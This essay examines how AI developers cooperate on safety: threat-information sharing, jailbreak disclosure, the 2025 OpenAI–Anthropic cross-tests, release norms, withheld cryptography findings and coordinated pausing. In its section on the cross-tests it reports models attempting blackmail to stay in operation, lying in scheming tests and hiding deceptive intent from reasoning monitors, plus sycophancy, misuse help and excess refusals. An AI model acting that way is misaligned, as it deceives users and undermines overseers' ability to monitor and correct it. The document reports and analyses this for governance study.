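Banks have shared warnings with their competitors since the late 1990s. A 1998 US presidential directive encouraged industries that run critical infrastructure to set up information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), and banks, hospitals, power companies and others did so. If a bank notices a new kind of fraudulent email, for example, it sends the details to its sector's centre, where analysts can remove the bank's name, add what they know from elsewhere and alert the other members. The alert carries a label showing how widely recipients may share it.

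Such a centre is vulnerable to free-riding, because a member can receive warnings without sending any. Suppose six members each have one flaw to report. A member that reports its flaw loses 2, in staff time and embarrassment, and each of the other five gains 1. If everyone reports, each member gains 5 and loses 2, for a net gain of 3. A member that keeps quiet while the others report gains the full 5. Keeping quiet always leaves a member 2 better off, whatever the others do, so this is another prisoner's dilemma, in which nobody reports and everyone gets 0.

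Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, at the University of Maryland, reached a similar result in 2003 with a mathematical model of companies that share security information, which they applied to the ISACs. Sharing could give the companies better security for less money, but without an added incentive, each company would try to benefit from the others' spending while holding back its own information. Their result is theoretical, and real companies also share out of professional habit or because their security staff know each other.

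Repeated dealings can sustain cooperation if members notice who isn't contributing. Removing the sender's name from a report spares the company embarrassment, but it also hides which members never send anything. If reports carry names, a member that sends nothing should be easier to spot in the Forum, which has only six members, than in a centre with hundreds. Even then, nobody can see what a company chooses to withhold.

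AI developers also risk more than banks do with each report they share. A bank's warning mostly describes criminals, whereas a jailbreak report describes a weakness in the sender's own product, and a report on a dangerous capability describes its strengths. Distillation reports are the most similar to what banks exchange, which may be why they are the example that became public.

The Trump administration also proposed an ISAC for AI in July 2025. It would be led by the Department of Homeland Security and would let companies share information about threats with the government as well as with each other. In February 2026 the department's official responsible for cybersecurity didn't know when it would be complete, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Meserole's preference for existing channels is a reason not to wait for it, though he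 runs one of them.

### Where sharing breaks down

In June 2026, Amazon researchers jailbroke Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released only days earlier. Both companies belong to the Forum, whose agreement covers such flaws, but the finding also reached the US government. According to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), officials gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable and another model, Mythos, without explaining the threat. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) recounts that the government then barred all foreign nationals from using Fable and that Anthropic cut off public access entirely. Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak was narrow.

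Public accounts don't establish whether Amazon told Anthropic first or used the Forum's channel. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often consult it about security risks. In any case, the other members saw that a flaw found by a competitor could take a product off the market within days. This gives them a good reason to fix their own flaws quickly, but also a reason not to disclose them.

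Fear of lawsuits also discourages sharing. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites legal scholars who warn that a developer may avoid documenting risks because the record could help prove negligence. Hospitals have the same worry. In Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, the health sector centre's security chief argues that companies need legal protection to discuss incidents candidly. FDD wants Congress to extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act explicitly to AI companies, and warns that exchanging user data or anything that affects prices could break antitrust law.

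Many flaws never enter the companies' channel because outsiders find them. Barton-Cooper, who has reported jailbreaks, and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both companies' programmes for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons require a confidentiality agreement. A researcher who reports a jailbreak to one company may therefore not be free to tell the other affected companies. The first company could choose to pass it on through the Forum. Anthropic has since opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks that allows researchers to tell other affected developers too.

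Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would notify every affected developer at once, then let the researcher publish after a limited period. A centre at Carnegie Mellon University has done this for ordinary software since 1988. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want the companies to disclose how much they use the Forum's channel. Both work in the field that would benefit from better access, but the gap they describe is real. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI evidence that its model would give instructions for building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

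Wider sharing is also risky because the details that help engineers close a jailbreak can help an attacker use it, and each additional company that holds the prompts could leak them. A summary is safer to send but may not be enough to reproduce the flaw. Keeping the group small limits leaks but leaves other developers exposed.

The Forum announced in February 2026 that it would try sharing information with frontier developers outside its membership, and in May it was still working on this. SpaceXAI is an obvious candidate. Chinese developers will be much harder to include, since some members are using the channel to catch them copying. Yet many Chinese developers release open-weight models, in which flaws last longest because the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. If a jailbreak works on both an American model and a Chinese open-weight one, attackers can keep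 using it on the Chinese model after the American company has fixed its own.

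## Testing each other's models and doing safety research together

A developer that lets a rival's researchers test its models can't choose which flaws they find, whereas one that reports its own flaws can choose which to disclose. In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results on August 27. They have not published a second round, although in 2026 they came close to signing a contract for more testing.

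### The 2025 exercise

The models were those on sale in mid-2025, and both companies have since replaced them. The two reports, OpenAI's and Anthropic's *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, give this set-up:

| | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini |
| Subjects | Obeying the right instructions, jailbreaks, false answers, scheming | Help with misuse, flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation, sabotage |
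| Method | Fixed sets of prompts, plus 13 scenarios in which the model acts as an agent | Thousands of simulated conversations, hand-built scenarios, and 50 open-ended investigations of each model |
| Main source of bias | OpenAI had developed many of the tests against its own models | Claude models summarised and scored much of the output |

Each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its models because they would have interrupted the tests. The results therefore apply to models with less protection than the public versions had. The tests did not include GPT-5 because OpenAI had not yet released it, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*.

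The companies also had to agree on publication, and they released their reports on the same day. Each therefore accepted criticism of its own models in return for criticising the other's, and neither had to face a bad report alone. OpenAI doesn't say whether either company could correct the other's draft, but it used its own report to respond to Anthropic's findings, mostly by pointing to improvements in GPT-5, which it had launched earlier that month.

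### What the tests found

The most serious results concerned misuse. Anthropic had Claude-based agents play users who wanted help with crimes. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini gave detailed assistance with drug synthesis, bioweapons and terrorist attacks, often after little more than a direct request. The Claude models and o3 resisted far more often, but o3 wrongly refused in about 4% of extreme edge cases, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

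Every model from both companies sometimes told simulated users what they wanted to hear. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were the most likely to endorse a user's delusions after resisting them at first. All the models would also attempt blackmail to stay in operation if a fictional scenario gave them a strong motive and a clear opportunity.

OpenAI's results on false answers depend heavily on whether the tester counts mistakes or correct answers. With web search switched off, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of OpenAI's factual questions, while o3 and o4-mini usually answered and made more mistakes. On one set of short questions, the ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and the Claude models. If two models each get half their answers right, one that answers 30 out of 100 questions gives 15 right answers and 15 wrong ones, while one that answers all 100 gives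 50 of each.

To test resistance to jailbreaks, OpenAI disguised 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways each. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but after reading a large selection of the failures, OpenAI's staff concluded that most of the gap came from the automated grader. It often marked a model down for steering a user towards something harmless instead of bluntly refusing. Claude's one real weakness was answering harmful questions phrased as history. OpenAI's o4-mini sometimes did the same. Asked how restaurant owners used to deceive health inspectors, it explained how to forge a year of temperature logs.

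The scheming tests put a model in situations where it can gain by being dishonest. In one, an agent can get a powerful tool only by promising its supervisor not to use it. OpenAI ran each of the 13 scenarios 100 times and found almost no difference overall between the two companies' models, but their written reasoning differed. When o3 planned to lie, it usually said so plainly in its reasoning, whereas Opus 4 tended to avoid words associated with lying even while it misled people. That makes Opus 4 harder to monitor, which Anthropic would want to know.

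### What each company learned

OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its existing research priorities, and that Anthropic's results on reasoning models confirmed its own. It didn't report discovering a serious flaw that it had missed. The main novelty for OpenAI was the choice of subjects, such as whistleblowing, "bizarre behavior" and spirituality. It credited GPT-5's better resistance to misuse partly to a new training method, but not to anything Anthropic had told it.

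A company has an obvious reason to say it already knew. But if OpenAI did know how readily GPT-4o would help a simulated terrorist, ignorance wasn't the main problem, and more testing by rivals would not have solved it. The external safeguards may have made the risk acceptable to OpenAI, and publication at least let other people judge for themselves.

Anthropic received a list of things to work on, including Claude's high rate of refusals and its weakness to questions about the past. It also valued the exchange of methods. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, Anthropic argued that no single team can explore all the ways to design a scenario.

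Neither set of results ranks the models fairly. Anthropic ran most of its tests in a text format that departs from OpenAI's recommended practice, which may have made OpenAI's reasoning models look worse. Some of its tests also required the tester to write the beginning of the model's answer, which OpenAI's interface doesn't allow outsiders to do. In one of OpenAI's tests, people had searched for conversations that made particular OpenAI models disobey their instructions, and OpenAI then replayed those conversations to Claude. Conversations tailored to one model's weaknesses often fail on another model, so Claude's high score on this test is less impressive than it looks. Models from both companies also sometimes recognised that they were being tested, which could have changed their behaviour.

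### The quarrel over access

On August 1, 2025, between the testing and the publication, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic had found that OpenAI's engineers were using its coding tool before the launch of GPT-5, which it called a direct violation of its terms of service. The terms forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems is standard in the industry.

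Safety testing and competitive testing were hard to separate. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, OpenAI had compared Claude with its own models on coding and creative writing, and on how the models handled self-harm and child sexual abuse material. Comparisons of the latter sort are ordinary safety work, but a company can also learn from them where its product lags. Anthropic said it would keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

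Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, told TechCrunch that the dispute was unrelated to the joint exercise and involved a different team. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access. The joint publication went ahead despite the dispute, but the episode showed how easily a commercial complaint could interrupt the cooperation.

### The contract nobody signed

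Early in 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other's models for flaws and dangers. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* revealed the talks in September. According to a Chinese summary of that story, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, each company would have had access to models the other already sold, but not to unreleased ones, and both would have promised not to keep data from the tests.

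OpenAI and Anthropic's deal to test each other's models reached the contract stage, but the companies then abandoned it "for unknown reasons", according to coverage quoted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026). Ehsan speculates that two risks got in the way. A tester could use the answers it collects to distil the model, and a rival's written warning could become evidence in a lawsuit if the developer launched the model anyway. Both risks already existed in 2025, when the companies tested each other's models and published the results, but a binding contract may have led their lawyers to examine them more closely.

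On September 15, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes Grok, proposed a more ambitious plan in which the major developers would open each new model to their rivals' safety tests before releasing it. According to 李's *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*, Musk responded to the worry about copying by saying that records of the tests would expose anyone who tried it. Musk also said that a company that ignored a rival's alarm would face "enormous" liability. That risk would give a developer reason to delay a dangerous launch, but its lawyers would also have reason to refuse the tests.

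Testing before release could delay a launch, whereas the 2025 exercise and the abandoned contract covered only models that customers were already using. It would also reveal the most, because rivals would learn how capable a new model was before the public did. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, this knowledge can make a close competitor cut corners. A rival could also raise a false alarm to delay a better product. SpaceXAI would get an early look at its competitors' best models, though they would also get an early look at Grok.

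By mid-September OpenAI had been discussing safety measures with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI、Anthropic、谷歌Deepmind展开合作，共同研究AI安全措施* (2026). The talks have so far publicly produced a plan for a standards body, but not another round of tests.

### Rivals or independent testers

Government testing institutes have already done what Musk wants rivals to do. In December 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 and gave the company their findings before the model's release, according to NIST, the US standards agency that housed the American institute. OpenAI could show them an unreleased model more easily than it could show Anthropic, because the institutes don't sell models.

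Rivals have an advantage in skill because their staff build similar systems every day and already have tests for their own models. Government institutes can bring in specialists on subjects such as weapons, but may have less experience training frontier models. Independent evaluators' methods are generally still immature. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are both expanding their work with these evaluators, despite many questions about the science and the evaluators' independence.

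In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, and as far as outsiders can tell, neither exaggerated the other's faults. Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4 on most measures, and OpenAI ranked the Claude models above its own at following a developer's instructions when a user pushed against them. The companies may have been honest, or they may have been polite because each held a critical report on the other. In either case, one exchange between two companies is very little evidence of how rivals generally assess each other.

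An independent evaluator doesn't gain customers when a model fails, but it has a different conflict of interest, because it may depend on the developer for access and might not be invited back after a harsh report. Publishing its review helps. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the danger from Anthropic's own models, and the company also published a separate review by the evaluator METR. Evaluators with lasting access inside a company could see more than a rival or a visiting institute.

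It makes sense for rivals to test each other's released models and exchange methods, and for independent evaluators to test unreleased models. The evaluators could still draw on the rivals' expertise by using the rivals' tests.

### Shared money, papers and tests

Companies can also do safety research together without opening their models to each other. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists announced the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, with more than $10 million to start. The fund pays outside researchers, mainly to develop new ways to evaluate models and probe them for dangerous abilities. The sum is small for the companies, given that Altman has said training GPT-4 alone cost more than $100 million. Outsiders can't easily tell whether any of the fund's grants has changed a member's model.

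Co-signing a paper takes even less effort. In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They argued that people can sometimes catch a model planning to misbehave by reading its written reasoning, but that new training methods could easily make this impossible. They asked developers to consider that risk when deciding how to train models. The paper gave rival companies a common position on a technical question before they had adopted different practices, but it didn't commit any of them to follow its advice.

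Sharing tests has had more practical results. According to its *Alignment Science Blog*, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool in which AI agents create situations to test another model, in October 2025. A second version in January 2026 added 70 scenarios. In March 2026 Anthropic released AuditBench, a set of 56 models in which researchers had implanted hidden behaviours, so that others can check whether their methods find them. Any developer can use these tools, including Chinese developers outside the Forum. But a developer can also train its model to pass a public test. Musk worries about this and wants several companies to test each model in different ways.

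A company also does not need a rival's permission to test a model that is already on sale. In July 2026 Anthropic (2026) published simulations involving models from six developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. An agreement still helps the tester get safeguards relaxed and find out whether a bad result comes from the model or the tester's set-up.

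### Does shared safety research speed up the race?

A model that gives fewer false answers is safer and sells better. Companies that share safety research may therefore help each other build better products sooner.

Rival developers have done safety research together at least once. In 2017 Christiano, Leike, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted a safe way to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down. They showed people pairs of short clips of an AI system's behaviour and asked which was better. A second system learned to predict these choices, and its predictions served as the reward for training the first.

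Five years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI then used a similar method to train ChatGPT, so safety research done jointly by two competitors became central to a product whose success in late 2022 greatly intensified the race.

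Christiano replied to this criticism in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He argued that companies would soon have found other ways to make their models useful, and that holding the method back would mostly have delayed progress and made the later jump more abrupt. Christiano was defending his own work, and nobody can test what would have happened without it, but his argument is plausible because companies had a strong commercial reason to look for such a method.

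The risk also differs between kinds of research. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. It concludes that research on shared protocols and on ways to verify that another party is keeping an agreement may be suitable for cooperation. The paper is about countries, but companies face much the same risks. A written procedure for handling a dangerous test result gives a competitor little help in building a better model, but a new training method might help a lot.

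Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, in which safety research advances at a fraction g of full speed, can help weigh the two effects. With the numbers used earlier (α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2), two firms can't sustain pacing at a hazard rate of 0.4, because the cutoff is 0.5. If sharing raises g to 3/4, firms give up less speed by waiting for safety research, so the cutoff falls to 0.25 and pacing becomes possible at the same hazard rate. But if the shared research speeds up capabilities by the same proportion, g stays at 1/2 and pacing is no easier. A shared test for whether a model will help build a bioweapon should mostly speed up safety research, while a shared fix for false answers could speed up both safety research and capabilities.

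## Agreeing on what to publish and release

Release norms are developers' shared expectations about what they publish, who gets access to a model first and which tests it must pass before release. They matter because a shared test for bioweapon risk does little good if a developer can ignore the result and launch anyway.

Some norms restrict publishing findings, such as a training method or a flaw in widely used software. Others restrict releasing models. If customers can reach a model only through the company's servers, the company can correct a mistake by adding a safeguard or switching the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable in June 2026. It can't take back a published finding, or an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

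### GPT-2 and staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the full version because it worried that people would use the model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released a version about a twelfth of the size, then larger ones in May and August, and looked for signs of misuse between releases. In November it released the full model, having found no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI called its initial decision to withhold the model an experiment and said that AI researchers would eventually have to settle on publication norms.

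By November the delay had stopped working. In August two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had released their own full-size copy of GPT-2, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 in computing to reproduce. Critics had called the delay a publicity stunt and an obstacle to research. The lack of visible harm was only limited evidence that they were right, because GPT-2 may have been too weak to do serious damage.

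Developers soon had a commercial reason to keep their models private. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through its own servers in 2020, which protected its revenue and let it block abusive users. But competition still affected who got access. In April 2022 OpenAI put its image generator DALL·E 2 behind a waiting list. In August Stability AI publicly released the weights of a comparable system, Stable Diffusion, and five weeks later OpenAI dropped the waiting list. OpenAI credited better safeguards, which may be part of the reason, but by then anyone could download a comparable image generator.

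### Promises to test before release

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. The first was to have both staff and outsiders red-team their models, which means attacking them to find dangerous behaviour. Nine more companies had signed by July 2024.

The original text applied only to models more powerful than any already on the market, so a company catching up with GPT-4 could skip the tests without breaking its commitment. In September 2023 the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best.

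Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence that each of 16 companies had met them by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

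These scores measure what companies disclose. A company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it, so the 17% may be too low. But a company could earn the points for testing by publicly describing its red-teaming, even if it had rushed a particular launch. The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anything, because some companies would have tested their models anyway.

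The commitments that twenty companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 were stricter on paper. Each company promised to define the level of risk it considered intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. Eight of the twenty, including all three Chinese signatories, failed to publish the safety framework they had promised, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria and gave them low scores. The wording was often too vague to tell whether a company had kept its commitments.

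Even if the frameworks were precise, each company would still set its own threshold, so two companies could both keep the Seoul promise while one released a model that the other would have held back. A rival's promise to meet a standard it wrote for itself does little to reassure a developer whose testers want another month.

### Giving defenders a head start

A model that finds software flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them, so developers have begun to give defenders access first. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that build or maintain important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

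OpenAI did something similar in September. It said its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), it planned to release the model broadly while initially limiting its most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers. This costs a company less than withholding the whole model, since it can still sell everything else. But it relies on safeguards to keep other users from accessing the dangerous capabilities, and a good jailbreak could bypass those safeguards.

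OpenAI partly matched Anthropic's restriction five months later, but it's unclear whether a norm was responsible. The companies have published no agreement to match each other, and OpenAI may just have been following its own risk policy. Government pressure is another possible reason, and outsiders can't easily distinguish it from a company's own restraint. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them.

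The companies expect the head start to be short. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

### The cryptography findings of 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic openly published its first results on cryptography. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures. The other works on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes.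 The world was already replacing its older algorithms with post-quantum ones, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, so new attacks could still influence which ones are chosen.

Anthropic and OpenAI also found weaknesses in cryptography that people do use, and kept the details secret. VandeHei reports that private talks with the government had been going on since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told officials that they were progressing much faster than expected on the relevant mathematics. They had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. On December 2 the NSA and two other US agencies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, and said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" to it.

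Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said their researchers had made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models, promptly reported them to the government, and then consulted it about what to disclose and when. The companies had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They were also strengthening safeguards to stop their models, including those used internally, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

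The July and December decisions suggest a rule under which a developer publishes an attack if it endangers no system in use, and otherwise tells the government and withholds the details. Neither company has stated such a rule, but it would be sensible for other developers to adopt it.

### Should the research stop too?

The New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA had gone further and asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). Reuters then reported that Anthropic had paused its research in October, and Google and OpenAI theirs in November, according to *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026). The NSA was also considering whether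 to require security clearances for such work and demand to see any discoveries first.

These reports rely on unnamed sources, and VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied. The joint statement mentions no pause. On December 8 the NSA said it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), but it did not say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*).

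Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure, particularly when people need time to protect systems. But she argues that cryptography becomes trustworthy by surviving attempts to break it, and that nobody can confine a mathematical discovery to one country or a few companies. If careful researchers stop, others may find the same weakness first. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that, and the joint statement cites it approvingly.

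The disagreement is over whether outsiders would find a weakness themselves or steal the discovery. Suppose two groups outside the agreement each have a 5% chance per month of finding a given weakness independently. The chance that at least one finds it within six months is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%. A pause at Anthropic and OpenAI would not reduce that chance. It would help only if outsiders would otherwise steal the discovery, as some intelligence officials feared China might, according to VandeHei.

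The case for a pause depends on theft being a bigger danger than independent discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI independently found weaknesses within a few months, which suggests that a third developer could too. This favours Goldwasser's position. Better security would also reduce the risk of theft without stopping the research, but it would have to be very good, and the companies have a poor record of publicly documenting how they protect model weights.

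### What software disclosure does differently

Software engineers have dealt with a similar problem for decades through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker and sets a deadline for a patch. The finder publishes the details after the maker releases the patch, and usually publishes them anyway if the deadline passes without one. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws, normally allows 90 days, and the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University allows 45.

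| | Ordinary software flaw | December 2026 cryptography findings |
|---|---|---|
| Who hears first | The software's maker | The US government |
| Who has to fix it | The maker, then its users | Everyone who uses the affected algorithms |
| Deadline for publishing details | Commonly 45 or 90 days | None announced |
| What the public hears before the fix | Usually nothing | That weaknesses exist, but not where |

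The deadline exists because a maker that can keep a flaw secret indefinitely has little reason to fix it quickly. It also protects the public from a recipient that would rather leave the flaw open. This is a concern with the NSA, which breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert quoted by Wheatley, complained that with the NSA one never knows "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots."

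A 90-day deadline would nevertheless be reckless here, because the world can't replace its encryption in 90 days. Developers could instead commit to a later date, or to publishing once certain critical systems have moved to the new standards. An independent body could check whether secrecy was still justified.

Announcing only part of a discovery also causes problems. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes a messy process in which neither the companies nor the government named the affected standards, so people speculated online. People also confused the secret findings with separate papers on post-quantum algorithms that Anthropic had published on November 30. Wheatley blames the news for a fall of more than 20% in the price of bitcoin.

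A partial announcement can also help attackers, because knowing that a flaw exists, and roughly where, makes it much easier to find. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the system that directs computers to websites. Software makers prepared patches in secret and released them together on July 8. Kaminsky planned to withhold the details for another month, but a second researcher worked out the main idea, and the details were public within two weeks.

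### When one developer doesn't hold back

Restrictions on a product lose their value when a rival offers the same ability to everyone. Suppose three developers limit their best hacking tools to defenders, and a fourth sells an equally good tool without checking who is buying it. Attackers buy from the fourth. The other three are still turning away customers, but their restrictions now protect almost nobody, so each has a reason to drop them.

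OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed and announce the adjustment, and its safeguards would have to remain more protective than the rival's. The provision is reasonable, since withholding a capability achieves little when attackers already have it. But if every company adopted such a provision, one careless release could lead them all to weaken their restrictions.

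An open-weight release is worse, because the developer can't take it back. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of an open model isn't a reliable safeguard either. The developers of Evo 2, an open model of DNA, excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from its training data. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black et al., 2025) showed that further training on human viruses restored some of the missing ability.

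Restraint by only some developers can still give defenders time. If open models trail the best closed ones by some months, defenders can use those months to find and patch flaws before attackers get equally good tools. This helps a lot with ordinary software, which a well-run organisation can patch in days or weeks, but much less with encryption, which takes longer to replace. Anthropic and OpenAI knew about the weaknesses before almost anyone else, but even they had planned to take several years to replace their own encryption. After speeding up, they still expect to need until the first half of 2027.

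## Agreeing to slow down or pause

Limiting who can use a finished model gives defenders a few months at best. To get more time, developers have to hold back the next model, and each wants its rivals to do the same. By early December 2026, no group of developers had announced an agreement to pause together, although OpenAI and Anthropic had each slowed down on their own.

### A scheme for pausing together

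Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, worked out how such an agreement might operate in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers hear about the failure and pause related work of their own.
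4. Researchers investigate the capability, and the developers put precautions in place.
5. Work resumes only once it meets set safety thresholds.

Suppose a company finds that its new model would give a novice real help with a biological weapon. It stops training, shelves the launch and tells its rivals, who stop training comparable models and check their existing ones. They all start again once they have safeguards that reliably block this help. A company that stopped alone would fall behind because it had tested carefully, but under this scheme it loses much less ground.

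Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a coordinated pause. In the first, pausing is voluntary and only public pressure holds developers to it. In the second, developers agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions. In the third, a single auditor tests every participant's models, and all participants pause if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

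If companies pause only under public pressure, one that reports a failed test reveals to its rivals that the capability is within reach and can only hope they stop too. An agreement to pause gives it more assurance, if the companies can detect violations and competition law allows the agreement. A shared auditor would make it harder for a company to avoid a pause by testing its own models less rigorously. The auditor could also tell the other companies to stop without revealing much about the model that failed. Only a legal requirement to pause binds a developer that thinks the danger is exaggerated.

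If one company's failure stops everybody, a company that is far behind has a reason to fail, because it has little to lose from a pause and would like the leader to stop. An auditor would help here too, since the company then couldn't declare its own failure.

### The 2023 letter

Earlier in 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, had made a much simpler request in an open letter. It asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk. No company paused, and Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, less than four months later. Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed.

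Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that the question was always "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about alignment research, but a weaker one about the other things a pause could have been for. Governments could have used six months to write rules, and companies to agree on tests.

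### OpenAI stops twice

In 2026 developers began to see their own models' behaviour as a reason to stop. On August 7, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its coming Astra model had critical cyber capabilities, and slowed work on it, according to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company also moved resources to safety during that month's pause in training.

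The Astra decision resembles the second step of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, because OpenAI slowed down in response to what a model might be able to do rather than harm it had already done. There is no public sign that rivals have paused too, which is the third step.

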